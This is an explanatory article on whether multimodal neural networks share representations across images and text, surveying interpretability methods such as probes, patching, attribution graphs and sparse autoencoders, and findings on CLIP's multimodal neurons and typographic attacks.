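# Shared Representations Across Modalities in Neural Networks, and Whether Later Layers Still Need the Input

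## What the question asks, and how it can be tested

A neural network converts its input into lists of numbers and transforms them through a series of layers, often several dozen. A representation is the pattern of numbers that the network holds for an input at a given layer. A modality is a kind of input, such as images, text or sound. Many current networks accept several modalities at once, so an old question about the mind now applies to them too. Does a concept such as "square" have the same representation whether the input is a picture or a word, or does each modality have its own?

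Some researchers hold that large networks form one code for all kinds of input, while others hold that each modality keeps separate machinery until a late stage. Some theories of human concepts propose that using a concept partly means going back to the senses. These views differ over what a network's later layers do, particularly whether they use only a finished summary of an image or use the image again. Most of the evidence from machines comes from vision-language models, which take images and text together and answer in text.

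For example, a user gives a vision-language model a picture of a red square to the left of a blue circle and types "What is left of the circle?" The model answers "a red square".

### From the picture to the answer

A neural network called a vision encoder first cuts the picture into small patches and computes a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. The encoder combines information across patches, so each patch's vector also reflects its surroundings.

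A connector then converts these vectors into a format that the language model can take in. LLaVA, the model introduced in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023), uses a single matrix, H = W·Z, where Z holds the encoder's features and H holds the converted vectors, each as long as the vector for a word. Qwen3-VL, a family of open models, uses a small two-layer network that compresses each 2 × 2 block of encoder features into one vector (Qwen Team, 2025, *Qwen3-VL Technical Report*). The results are image tokens, the positions in the language model's sequence that carry pieces of the image.

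*The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (Cui, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) uses pictures much like the one above, with three coloured squares in a row or column. Each picture comes with a question about the colour of the square on a given side of a reference square. In the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL, each picture became a 12 × 12 grid of image tokens, and each square took up a 2 × 2 block, or four of the 144 tokens.

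The question goes through fewer steps than the image. A lookup table gives each word or piece of a word its own vector, called a text token. The language model receives a single sequence, usually the image tokens followed by the text tokens, and at the last position it computes a probability for every possible next word.

Each position in the sequence carries a running vector, the residual stream, to which every layer adds its output. In simplified form, the vector h at position i changes from layer l to the next like this:

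h(i, l+1) = h(i, l) + attention(i, l) + feedforward(i, l)

The feedforward part of a layer processes each position separately, and only attention moves information between positions. Attention computes a query for each position, and a key and a value for every position that the query can attend to. It then averages the values, giving more weight to those whose keys better match the query, and the layer adds this average to the residual stream at the query's position.

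In most of these models, each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so if the picture comes first, the image tokens cannot contain any information from the question. The four tokens of the red square hold the same vectors whether the user asks what is left of the circle or what colour the background is. The model has to pick out the object in question at the text tokens or at the last position, and both get visual information only through attention.

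### Adapter, native and cross-attention models

An adapter model consists of an encoder, a connector and a language model, in that order. Its builders attach a pretrained vision encoder to a language model that has already learned from text. Liu and colleagues trained such a model in two stages. They first froze the encoder and the language model and trained only the matrix W, on 595,000 images with captions. They then trained W and the language model together on instructions and answers about images, with the encoder still frozen. Because the language model learns to process text before it receives any images, adapter models are useful for testing whether images are represented in a code the language model already uses.

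*Too Late to Recall* (Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues, 2025) defines a natively multimodal model as one that learns from images and text together from the start. It sorts 14 models into eight adapter models, five native models (including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash) and one cross-attention model. It classes Qwen2.5-VL as an adapter model with unusually heavy multimodal training. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (An, Lu and colleagues, 2026) classes the same model as native, because that paper classifies models by how closely the architecture joins the modalities, not by training history. A finding about "native models" can therefore mean different things in different papers.

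Most current models still have a separate encoder, but some native models do not. *From Pixels to Words* (2026) gives Fuyu and EVE as early examples, in which image patches enter the language model directly. In *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?*, Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026) trained matched families of models with and without an encoder to see what replaces it. In the models without one, the early layers of the language model in effect became the encoder. The vectors at the image positions moved away from their starting values at much earlier layers than in the models with an encoder, while text tokens went through almost the same processing in both families.

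A cross-attention model keeps the image tokens out of the text sequence. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) cites ViLBERT and LXMERT as early cases, with separate streams for images and text and cross-attention layers between them. *Flamingo* (Alayrac, Donahue and colleagues, 2022) applied the idea to a large frozen language model by placing new layers between the existing ones. In these new layers, the queries come from the text and the keys and values from 64 visual tokens that summarise the image. Each new layer multiplies its output by tanh(α) before adding it to the residual stream. Since α starts at zero, the model begins training as an unchanged language model, and the image affects its output only as training moves α away from zero.

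A standard cross-attention model does not update its image embeddings from layer to layer (*CASA*, Böhle, Royer et al., 2025). Every cross-attention layer reads the same encoder output through its own projections, so late layers get the image in the same state as early ones. In the design that is now dominant, image tokens are inserted into the sequence and every layer rewrites them.

Qwen3-VL receives image tokens at the input and also adds features from three levels of its vision encoder to the image positions in the first three layers of the language model, a technique known as DeepStack. Du, Nian and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models*, tested which entry point determines an answer by feeding the entry points two versions of a photograph that differed only in whether one object was red or blue. In the 8- and 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL models,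 recolouring the object at the input alone changed 65 to 74 per cent of answers about its colour, while recolouring it at the later entry points changed none. In the original DeepStack model, the figures were 5 per cent for the input and 63 per cent for the later entry points. Since models with similar architectures learned to rely on different routes, the architecture alone is not enough to predict which route a trained model uses.

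### What "returning to the input" can mean

In discussions of these models, "going back to the image" covers three different operations.

Re-encoding means passing the image, or a crop of it, through the vision encoder again. For example, a program could cut out the region to the left of the circle, enlarge it and submit it as a new image. Of the three operations, only re-encoding starts from pixels, so only it can add detail missing from the earlier encoding.

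A late layer can also read the image tokens at its own depth. At layer 20 of a model with inserted tokens, the last position may attend to the four tokens of the red square. By then, each token's representation is its original embedding plus everything the earlier layers have added, so attending to the image's positions in the sequence retrieves information that has already been processed.

Alternatively, the late layer may read only text tokens that already contain visual information. Suppose that at layer 12 the word "circle" in the question attended to the image, and its representation now includes the circle's location. The last position can then get the location from that word. *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports such a mechanism, in which models attach an object's location to the word for it in the question.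 The paper calls the added component a spatial ID.

*Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (Salazar, Frank and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two pathways. In the direct pathway, the last position reads the image tokens itself. In the text-mediated pathway, it reads text tokens that have already absorbed the visual information. Most of these models encode the pixels once, so within a single pass visual information can reach the last position only through these two pathways. This is also true during longer answers, because for each new word the model runs its language layers at one more position, which reads stored keys and values from the image tokens, and does not run the encoder again. Systems that re-encode during reasoning do so between passes, by adding new image tokens to the sequence.

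### Three claims that can come apart

The idea that a network "works with a shared code" combines three claims, and people often wrongly treat evidence for one as evidence for all three.

The sharing claim concerns form: the representation that the picture of a red square produces matches, in some measurable way, the one that the words "a red square" produce. The use claim concerns cause: later layers compute the answer from that common representation, and changing it would change the answer. The sufficiency claim concerns what else the layers need. With Q for the question, Y for the answer, X for the image and h for the code, it holds when

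p(Y | h, Q) = p(Y | h, X, Q)

so that once the code is known, the image adds nothing to the prediction of the answer.

A representation can be shared across modalities but be of no use if it forms too late. Venhoff and colleagues argue that in some adapter models, a recognisable representation of the pictured thing forms only after the layers that would look up facts about it have run. Later layers can also use a shared representation but need more information than it contains. For example, they might take "square" from it and still read the image tokens to find the exact shade of red. The sufficiency claim can also hold when the sharing claim fails, if the text tokens carry everything the answer needs in a format that no sentence would produce.

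Sufficiency also depends on the question. The summary "Red square, left of blue circle" is enough to say what is left of the circle, but not whether the square has a blurred edge. For the same model, the summary will tend to appear sufficient when the test questions are easy and insufficient when they require fine detail.

### What the data-processing inequality rules out

A theorem from information theory seems at first to settle part of the matter. The mutual information I(X;h) measures, in bits, how much knowing h reduces uncertainty about X. Suppose that an image X determines a first summary h₁, and that h₁ alone determines a second summary h₂, which makes a strict chain X → h₁ → h₂. The data-processing inequality then states that

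I(X;h₂) ≤ I(X;h₁)

The proof takes two lines. The information that both summaries together hold about X can be split in two ways:

I(X;h₁) + I(X;h₂ | h₁) = I(X;h₂) + I(X;h₁ | h₂)

In a strict chain, h₂ contains no information about X that is not already in h₁, so the second term on the left is zero. The last term on the right cannot be negative, so the inequality follows.

A picture shows a circle and a square, and the square is either red or green and either left or right of the circle. If the four possible pictures are equally likely, specifying one takes two bits. If h₁ records both colour and side but h₂ keeps only colour, then h₂ holds one bit, and later computation on h₂ alone cannot recover the side. To answer a question about position, the system would have to use an earlier representation or the input.

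Vision-language models are not strict chains of summaries, mainly because of attention. Before the first layer, the vector at the last position is the same for every picture, so it holds zero bits about the image. By the final layer, it must hold enough information for the model to say "red square". The data processing inequality would forbid this increase if each vector at that position depended only on the one in the previous layer, but at every layer the position can draw on all the image and text tokens that precede it. The inequality does apply to the whole set of vectors at one layer in a model where the image enters only at the bottom, but that set includes the image tokens, so it is hardly a summary. In cross-attention models, and in the first layers of Qwen3-VL, even the whole set does not form a chain, because encoder output also enters above the bottom.

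Residual connections also weaken the picture of successive summaries, because each layer adds to the stream instead of replacing it. An early signal can persist through many layers unless something cancels or overwhelms it. A later block therefore receives the sum of what all earlier blocks wrote, not only the output of the block just before it. The vector at each layer is still a function of the vector at the layer before, so residual connections do not break a chain by themselves.

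The theorem also cannot show whether a network can use the information it retains, which is what matters for the use claim. In a network without randomness, and for a finite set of images, no information is lost as long as every image produces a different vector, however slight the difference. But the information may be in a form that no later layer can use. Only experiments on trained models can show whether it is usable.

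### The research tools

A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a property from a representation. A linear probe computes ŷ = Wh + b from a vector h. To test for a shared code, a researcher can train a probe for "square" on text and try it on images. Success shows that the property is present in an easily readable form, but not that the model uses it. Cui and colleagues trained probes on 90 images to predict an object's place in a row from that object's image tokens. The probes were nearly perfect on 30 new images, yet swapping only those tokens between images did not reliably change the model's answer.

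The logit lens needs no training. It takes a vector from a middle layer and turns it into scores for words, using the step that the model normally applies only to the last vector. If the tokens of the red square give a high score to "red", their vectors already point in the direction that the model uses to produce that word. A low score is harder to interpret, since the information can be present in another format. *Visual Instruction Tuning Aligns Modalities through Abstraction* (Palacios, Basile and colleagues, 2026) compared the logit lens with a linear probe on multiple-choice questions about images. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA, a linear probe on the last position roughly matched the full model's accuracy by about layer 14. The logit lens did so only in later layers, so using it alone would make the answer seem to form later than it does.

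Sparse autoencoders look for the parts of a code without a list of properties drawn up beforehand. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild a vector h as a sum of directions,

h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

with a penalty that keeps most of the strengths f at zero for any one input. Each direction d is a candidate feature, something that responds to one recognisable property. A feature that becomes active for the picture of a red square and also for the phrase is evidence of sharing, at least for that one property. The rest of the two vectors may still differ. The reconstruction is never exact, the set of features depends on the training data and on how many directions the researcher allows, and a feature's activity shows nothing about its effects until someone changes its strength and watches the output.

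Patching is a direct test of cause. It copies activity from one run of a model into another. For the running example, the original run would use the red square and a second run a picture with a green triangle in its place, with the same question. The researcher copies the image-token vectors at, say, layer 20 from the second run into the first and lets the remaining layers finish. If the answer changes to the triangle, something after layer 20 was still drawing on the image tokens. If it stays the same, and copying the text tokens changes it instead, the relevant information had already moved into the text. Salazar and colleagues measure the effect with a restoration score:

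(P_patched − P_original) / (P_second − P_original)

where each P is the probability of the second picture's answer in the run named. If that probability is 0.02 in the original run, 0.92 in the second and 0.47 after patching, the score is 0.5. Patching reveals only the role of whatever differs between the two pictures, at the positions that the researcher chose to copy. Cui and colleagues would have concluded that the image tokens do not carry position, had they stopped at the tokens of the squares. When they swapped the surrounding strips of background as well, the answers followed.

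Attention knockout blocks chosen positions from reading others. Before attention turns its match scores into weights, the researcher sets the scores for the blocked pairs to minus infinity, so their weights become zero and the remaining weights increase to keep the total the same. Applying knockout from a certain layer upward tests whether later layers can do without the image tokens. If performance collapses, the blocked connections were necessary, but if it holds up, the model may still use them when they are available and rely on others when they are not. Salazar and colleagues found such a case in object recognition. Palacios and colleagues combine knockout with layer skipping, in which the image tokens also bypass a block of layers unchanged. This separates layers that transfer visual information to the text from layers that only process it in place.

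To test sufficiency, Salazar and colleagues replace the image with random noise and patch in, at every layer, the text-token vectors from a run with the real image. A correct answer then has to come from the text tokens. They also check how well the model can guess from the question alone. On their simple images of coloured shapes, accuracy fell from 100 per cent with the image to about 25 per cent without it, which is chance level with four options. The patched vectors come from a run in which the text tokens could take information from the image at every layer. Even a perfect score in the noise test would therefore show that the text tokens end up with enough information to answer, but not how early they could have stopped using the image.

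## How later layers build concepts from earlier features

According to all three views, a network's later layers compute new properties from ones that earlier layers have already detected. The views differ on which properties these are and whether pictures and words share them. Researchers first studied this reuse in detail in image classifiers, which take no text.

### Curves, cars and dog heads

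Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, studied InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into categories. Each neuron takes its input from a small area of the previous layer, and its activity is

a = ReLU(w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b)

where a₁, a₂ and so on are the activities of earlier neurons at each place in that area. The weights w and the constant b come from training, and ReLU turns negative totals into zero. An earlier neuron with a positive weight excites the later one, and an earlier neuron with a negative weight inhibits it.

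One fairly early layer contains neurons that respond to curved lines with a radius of about 60 pixels, each at its own orientation. Their main inputs are line detectors and simpler curve detectors. A 5 × 5 grid of weights connects a simple curve detector to a more advanced one of the same orientation. The positive weights in the grid lie along a curve, so the advanced detector becomes active when the simple one responds to short stretches of curve all along a longer one. Simple detectors for the opposite orientation have negative weights in the same places. To check this interpretation, Olah and colleagues set the weights of curve detectors by hand, and these detectors behaved much like the trained ones.

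Later in the network, a car detector combines the outputs of detectors for windows, car bodies and wheels. Windows excite it in the upper part of its input area and inhibit it in the lower part, and wheels do the reverse. It therefore responds to how the parts are arranged, which neither the window detector nor the wheel detector registers. In an example with invented numbers, a part in its proper place has a weight of +2, a misplaced part has a weight of −1, and the bias b is −3. A window above a wheel gives 2 + 2 − 3 = 1, so the neuron is active. A wheel alone gives 2 − 3 = −1 and an upside-down car gives −1 − 1 − 3 = −5, both of which ReLU turns into zero.

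Building a concept can also mean discarding information. InceptionV1 detects dog heads through two mirrored pathways, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right. These pathways inhibit each other over several layers, and a later neuron responds to heads facing either way. That neuron's activity alone doesn't show which way the dog is facing.

These are a few circuits from a large network, and Olah and colleagues did not explain the many small connections that curve detectors also have. They also found curve detectors in AlexNet, VGG19 and a ResNet, but they say they have only anecdotal evidence that the same circuits recur across networks.

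### How much depth a feature needs

Fel, Béthune and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity*, measured how much processing a feature requires. They extracted 10,000 features from the second-to-last layer of ResNet50, an image classifier with residual connections, and checked how well a linear probe could recover each one from earlier layers. Their complexity score for a feature z of an image x is

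K(z, x) = 1 − (1/n) · Σ I_V(f_l(x) → z)

where f_l(x) is the representation at layer l, and the sum runs over n layers. I_V is V-information, which measures how much a decoder of limited power, here a linear probe, can learn about z. Mutual information stays the same if someone encrypts an image, because the key could restore it, but V-information drops because the probe cannot decrypt anything. If a perfect readout counts as 1, a feature that the probe can read at all of ten layers has a complexity of 0, and one that it can read only at the last has a complexity of 0.9.

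Sky, sea, simple lines and watermarks had low complexity scores, while ears, whiskers and insect legs had high ones. Simple features dominated early in training, and complex ones emerged gradually. The features that most influenced the network's decisions tended to be simple, and as training went on, they could be read from earlier and earlier layers. Fel and colleagues compare this to sedimentation, because the features the network relies on most settle into the early layers, where later layers can build on them.

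The same study found that simple features mostly bypass the intermediate layers through the residual connections. An early layer may have computed a colour signal found in the second-to-last layer, so depth alone is weak evidence of abstraction. Similarly, finding the exact red of a square in a late layer of a vision-language model does not show that the layer retrieved it from the image tokens. To show that a late layer built a feature, a researcher has to show that it was not already available or trace the earlier features that produced it.

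The scores come from one network, and the method assumes that each layer makes a feature as easy to read linearly as possible. If a layer instead keeps a feature in another format for later use, the method overestimates the feature's complexity.

### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Tracing a computation is harder in a language model than in InceptionV1 because the attention weights differ for every input and many neurons seem to respond to several unrelated things. Attribution graphs work around both problems.

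The researchers first train transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders. A transcoder receives the input of a feedforward block and learns to predict the block's output through a large set of features, few of them active at once. The researchers then put the transcoders in place of the feedforward blocks. For one particular prompt, they freeze the attention weights and the remaining nonlinear steps at the values they had on that prompt, which makes the influence of one feature on another a simple product. In the notation of Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, the influence of a source feature s on a target feature t is

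A(s→t) = a(s) · w(s→t)

where a(s) is the activity of s, and w(s→t) is the change in t's input for each unit of that activity. The weight w depends on the direction that s adds to the residual stream, on what the frozen layers do to that direction, and on the direction that t responds to. If s has an activity of 3 and the weight is 0.5, s contributes 1.5 to t. The contributions from all sources, including an error term for whatever the transcoders fail to reproduce, add up to t's total input.

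*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied this kind of analysis to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. The model completes one of the paper's prompts, "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", with "Austin", although the prompt doesn't mention Texas.

In the graph, the word "Dallas" activates features for Dallas, which excite features for Texas. Separately, the word "capital" activates features that make the model more likely to name a capital city next. The Texas and capital-city features together excite features that favour "Austin", and the model produces that word. The chain through Texas is the main route, but the Dallas features also connect directly to the "Austin" features.

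A graph like this describes the substitute model with its transcoders, so it is a hypothesis about the original model. Lindsey and colleagues tested it by changing the Texas step in Claude 3.5 Haiku itself. When they replaced the Texas features with California features, the answer changed to Sacramento. Later layers were combining whatever state was represented with the request for a capital. The swap does not show where the Texas information came from, and some of it may already be in the initial vector for "Dallas". The graph also does not explain why one position attended to another, because the method freezes attention.

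A photograph of the Dallas skyline might not start the same chain, because Venhoff and colleagues describe some adapter models that recognize what an image shows in later layers.

### A running count of characters

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in fixed-width text, a task that requires intermediate results the input does not contain. The model receives a sequence of token numbers, not an image of the page. To predict a line break, it has to compute how many characters the current line contains, how long lines usually are in the document, and how long the next word will be. In one example, the line held 42 characters out of a maximum of 50. The next word, "aluminum", did not fit because it needed nine more characters, including the space before it.

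The vector for a word can include that word's own length, but not the number of characters before it on the line. To get that count, the model has to use attention to add up the lengths of several tokens. After layer 1, a linear probe already explains 98.5 per cent of the count's variation. In a finer test, probes that pick one of 150 possible counts are typically off by about five characters.

Gurnee and colleagues found ten features in the first two layers that each respond to a range of counts, such as 35 to 55. The ranges overlap, so the combination of active features indicates the count more precisely than any single feature does. The average vectors for the 150 counts lie along a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95 per cent of their variation.

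In the later steps, attention heads, the parallel units within an attention layer, use this curve to compare the current count with the line width. A head in effect rotates the curve for one quantity to line up with the curve for the other at a fixed offset, so the match score is high when the number of remaining characters falls within a certain range. Several heads with different offsets together give a precise estimate of the space left. The model represents this estimate and the length of the likely next word in nearly perpendicular directions, so one linear boundary separates words that fit from words that do not.

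Two interventions support this account. Gurnee and colleagues removed the directions that represent the count from an early layer, which had a large effect on the model's predictions only where the next token was a line break. In three adjacent early layers, they also replaced the count at the last two words with the average vector for a different count, and this changed whether the model broke the line. Later layers were using the stored count and did not recount to correct it.

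The team made little progress with ordinary probing and patching before they had an attribution graph. They later realised that they had trained probes for quantities the model does not represent cleanly, such as a mixture of position and line width. A failed probe can therefore mean the researcher looked for the wrong intermediate result.

### How visual features combine with meaning

Yang and colleagues extended attribution graphs to a vision-language model, the 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, Google's family of open models. The model's vision encoder supplies 256 image tokens, and its language model has 34 layers. Unlike in most such models, each image token can attend to all the others, including those that come after it. The researchers trained a transcoder for each layer on text, captioned photographs, and images with questions and answers. They labelled features by looking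 at the images and texts that activated them most, then grouped similar features by hand.

Features that combine a visual pattern with a meaning appeared only from around layer 20. Earlier features mostly belonged to one modality, and the visual ones became less local with depth, from textures and individual digits to whole objects. Yang and colleagues also compared transcoders trained on text alone with ones trained on text and images, and found the largest difference in reconstruction error in the middle layers, around layer 15. They take this as a sign that the modalities are integrated there. But each transcoder was scored on its own kind of data, so the comparison is weak evidence of where the two kinds of feature first interact.

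<br>

In a causal test, the model received a picture of Mars and the words "This is the planet". Suppressing the visual features for Mars in the middle layers, and activating the ones that a picture of Earth had produced, changed both the later features and the output to ones related to Earth. The later layers were building on the visual features, as the later layers of Claude 3.5 Haiku built on its features for Texas.

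Other cases are more ambiguous. When the model processed an image of "1 + 2", its intermediate layers contained visual features for the numeral 3, which suggests that part of the addition used visual features. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they have difficulty distinguishing features that carry out a calculation from features that represent its result. A picture of Mars also activated features for space shuttles, although neither the picture nor the text contained one. In high layers, sea otters, seals and beavers activated some of the same features because they look alike. Those layers could have computed the visual similarity, or the residual stream could have carried it up from the vision encoder.

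A picture of a hand with six fingers shows how building on earlier features can go wrong. The encoder's output strongly emphasised the general category "hand", and hand features in the language model activated features for "five". The model had features that could count visually, but the association between hands and five outweighed them.

Yang and colleagues ran their interventions on the model with transcoders in place, judged the results by inspection, and studied only one model. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) give a reason for stricter tests in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, named after a 2009 brain-imaging study in which standard statistics found apparent responses to human emotions in a dead salmon. They point out that probing, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of networks with random, untrained weights. Repeating an analysis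 on such a network would show how much of a circuit comes from the method.

### Neurons or learned features?

Researchers developed transcoders and sparse autoencoders because many had come to believe that single neurons are the wrong unit for understanding networks. Olah and colleagues had found a neuron in InceptionV1 that responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Such mixtures make weights hard to interpret, because if two connected neurons each have five unrelated meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections.

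They explained this by superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over several of them. For example, they saw the feature from a car detector spread, in the next layer, across neurons that mainly responded to dogs. A space with n dimensions has at most n directions that are all exactly perpendicular to each other, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n. If the directions for "car" and "dog" overlap by 0.1, a dog of strength 1 produces a false car signal of only 0.1. Such errors rarely do harm as long as few features are active at once. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Anthropic (2023) concluded that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding and used sparse autoencoders to look for better units.

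In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata (2026) now rejects that explanation, including the car example that Cammarata had helped to find. Cammarata argues that the circuit shows ordinary generalisation, because no later neuron reads out the combination of dog neurons that supposedly stored the car. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, attributes the confusing late layers of InceptionV1 to flaws in its architecture. Almost none of the last-layer neurons in the original network were interpretable, but Cammarata judged 99 to 100 per cent of them easy to interpret in a network with later architectural improvements and the same size and training data. Smaller versions had coarser neurons, such as one for many kinds of car, while larger versions had a neuron for each kind.

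Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative activity as separate halves and estimates that, in the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90 per cent of these halves have one main job and about 7 per cent have two related jobs. Apparent mixtures often come from a neuron gradually extending what it detects. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". The percentages come from preliminary audits and depend on how much weight weak activity is given and what counts as one job.

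In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) of Anthropic looked at what neurons contribute to the output as well as what activates them. A neuron in a language model always adds a multiple of the same vector to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama 3.1 raises the probability of "John" in two seemingly unrelated contexts, text about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and text about the author of the fourth Gospel. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less.

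That result is narrower than Cammarata's claim, because a neuron could still serve different purposes on different occasions. The result also depends on the J-lens, a method for turning vectors from intermediate layers into words. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that noisy data from some text positions distort the J-lens and proposed a corrected version. Shone and Dunlap also report that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although most of those neurons represent something related to the fact.

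How many neurons a model needs is also in dispute. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, switched off the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations in the specialised blocks of one Qwen model, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9 per cent. They still describe some neurons as responding to genuinely unrelated things. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, allowed the same rise in error in 23 open models and counted the neurons that each had to keep. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons kept fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent as the models grew, but the number kept per token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. People would have to group that many neurons before they could read the circuit as a sequence of steps.

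Learned features do not remove that problem, since each graph in Yang and colleagues' study still contained up to about 2,000 features, which people had to sort. Learned features may also be no sparser than neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons in the feedforward blocks are as sparse a basis as the features of sparse autoencoders, and traced circuits directly on the neurons.

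Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects no superposition in the neurons of feedforward blocks, because interference would make their computations too noisy, but expects the residual stream to be compressed, because it has to carry much more information. This difference would explain evidence on both sides. If this is right, researchers could work out what a layer computes by examining its neurons, but would still need other tools to interpret what layers pass to one another, including everything stored at the image tokens.

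Those other tools usually treat a feature as a direction, but *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) shows that this can fail. Hewitt trained a single vector that steered a language model towards four different tasks, depending only on how strongly it was added. In another experiment, two vectors each steered the model towards one task, but their sum steered it towards a third, unrelated task. A direction can therefore have one effect at the strength a researcher tests and a different one at the strength the network normally uses.

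## The view that models form one code for all modalities

The main theoretical reason to expect one code for all modalities is that a model could learn a fact once and use it with any kind of input. For example, if a photograph of the Dallas skyline activated the same features for Texas as the word "Dallas", the model would not have to learn again from images which state Dallas is in. Because a model has a limited number of weights, and pictures, sentences and recordings often concern the same things, training should favour early layers that convert every kind of input into a common form, and later layers that process that form in the same way whatever the input was.

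### A loss that rewards matching

Some training methods reward a common code directly. The best-known example is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. It has an image encoder and a text encoder, each of which turns its input into a single vector. Radford, Kim and colleagues trained the two encoders together on 400 million image-text pairs in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). Their contrastive loss is low when an image's vector is more similar to its own caption's vector than to those of other captions.

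For a batch of N pairs, let s(i, j) be the cosine similarity between image i and caption j, which ranges from −1 to 1. The probability that the model assigns to the correct caption for image i is

p(i) = exp(s(i, i)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(s(i, j)/τ)

where the sum runs over all N captions. The temperature τ sets how much a difference in similarity counts, and a lower temperature makes it count more. Let q(i) be the corresponding probability of picking the correct image for caption i. The loss is

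L = −(1/2N) · Σᵢ [log p(i) + log q(i)]

Suppose a batch contains only a red square and a blue circle, each with its caption. Matched pairs have a similarity of 0.8, mismatched pairs have a similarity of 0.2, and the temperature is 0.1. Dividing by the temperature gives 8 and 2, so

p = e⁸ / (e⁸ + e²) ≈ 2981 / (2981 + 7.4) ≈ 0.9975

The negative natural logarithm of 0.9975 is about 0.0025. All four terms are equal in this example, so the whole loss is also about 0.0025, and further training can reduce it very little.

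Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, which makes the task much harder. If all 32,767 wrong captions had a similarity of 0.2, the probability of the correct one would drop to about 0.012 and the loss would rise to about 4.4. To lower the loss, the encoders have to capture enough of an image's content to distinguish its caption from tens of thousands of others. Training also adjusts the temperature, which starts at 0.07.

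The loss depends only on differences between similarities, so it would be the same if the values in the example were 0.3 and −0.3 instead of 0.8 and 0.2. CLIP's training therefore pushes an image closer to its own caption than to other captions, but it does not require the two vectors to coincide. Image and text representations can still occupy different regions of a space meant to be shared, a separation called the modality gap. CLIP also compares the outputs of its two encoders only at the end, so it has no later layers that compute anything from the common code. CLIP alone therefore cannot show whether later layers would use the form of sharing that the loss produces.

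### Spider-Man in photographs, drawings and writing

*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) examined the neurons of CLIP's image encoder. One neuron near the end of the network responded to photographs of Spider-Man in costume, drawings of him and pictures of the written word "spider". By contrast, a person detector in InceptionV1 responded to photographs of faces but not significantly to drawings of them or to text. Goh and colleagues called the CLIP neurons multimodal because they resemble "concept cells" in the human brain, which respond to both a person's photograph and their written name.

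Other neurons were just as broad. One responded to smiles and words such as "joy", and another to the colour yellow and the written words "banana" and "lemon". Neurons for parts of the world responded to the right area of an unlabelled map. Goh and colleagues judged 76 per cent of a sample of 50 neurons from the last convolutional layer interpretable, and another 18 per cent responded to several unrelated things, each interpretable. Not every concept had its own neuron. OpenAI reported that CLIP could often recognise that a photograph was taken in San Francisco, although its researchers found no neuron for the city.

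The team also tested how the encoder represents written words in general. They ran pictures of words through the image encoder and subtracted the average activity for 10,000 words. The closest neighbours of "France" included "French" and "Paris". The vector for "King" minus "Man" plus "Woman" sometimes gave "Queen", provided the team left out neurons that responded to spelling.

The Spider-Man neuron shows that one network can link very different-looking pictures by their meaning. The term "multimodal" makes this finding sound broader than it is, because all the inputs to CLIP's image encoder are images. The encoder receives photographs, drawings and pictures of the word "spider" as pixels. Typed text goes to a separate network, the text encoder, so the finding does not show that typed words and pictures activate the same neurons.

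CLIP's mistakes show that this link affects its output. When Goh and colleagues wrote "pizza" eight times over a photograph of a chihuahua, the probability CLIP assigned to "pizza" rose to 83.7 per cent, and that of "chihuahua" fell from 17.5 to 1.5 per cent. Researchers call this a typographic attack. Here, though, CLIP might only have matched the written word to a label with the same spelling.

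Other attacks rule out that explanation. Goh and colleagues attached a linear probe to the image encoder, so the text encoder played no part in choosing the label. The text they added to the images also differed from the target label. On 1,000 photographs, the word "trash" produced "waste container" 95.4 per cent of the time, "meow" produced "Siamese cat" 46.5 per cent, and dollar signs produced "piggy bank" 36.4 per cent. The writing had changed the image features that the probe used, through an association with the object.

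The attacks also show a drawback of sharing. If one neuron responds to both piggy banks and dollar signs, its activity alone does not show which of them is in the picture. Similarly, the activity of the dog-head neuron in InceptionV1 does not show which way the head is facing. To distinguish an actual dog from the word "dog", a later layer has to use information from other neurons.

Researchers disagree about how far CLIP represents written words and objects as having the same meaning. In people, a word written on a picture interferes with naming the picture, and the effect depends on how the word and picture are related in meaning. *Language-biased image classification* (2022) tested CLIP on images with words printed over them and found a bias towards the words that did not depend on this relationship. The study concluded that the image encoder recognises written words but does not give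 them the same semantic representation as images. Goh and colleagues had selected neurons and attack words that showed strong effects, so their examples may be unusually good cases of shared representation.

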